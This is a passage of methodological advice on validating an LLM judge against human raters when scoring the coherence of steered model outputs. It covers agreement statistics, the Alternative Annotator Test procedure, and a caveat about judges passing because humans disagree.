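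The researcher should report agreement separately for each steering strength. Texts at the same strength may differ little in coherence, which lowers the agreement coefficients even when the raters are accurate. The researcher should also report the average difference in points between two raters, which doesn't depend on how much the texts vary, and each rater's mean, which shows differences in leniency. Sixty texts per strength give only a rough estimate. For two raters and an intraclass correlation of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.74.

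To decide whether a judge can replace a human rater, the researcher could use the method that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts, so it could run separately at each strength:

1. Leave out one human rater.
2. For each text, measure how far the judge's score and the left-out rater's score are from the scores of the remaining raters.
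3. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and how often the reverse is true.
4. Test whether the judge's share is larger than the rater's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human work.
5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test compares the judge with the performance of human raters rather than with an arbitrary kappa threshold. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models and ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets.

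A judge can also pass because the human raters disagree with each other. Suppose three raters give an answer 1, 3 and 5, and the judge gives it 3. The judge is closer to the other two raters than the person who gave 1 is, and the same holds for the person who gave 5. It ties with the person who gave 3. A judge that gave every text a 3 would do just as well on texts like this without measuring coherence. Researchers should therefore also check that the judge's scores rise and fall with the average human score at the middle steering strengths, where human raters are likely to disagree most.
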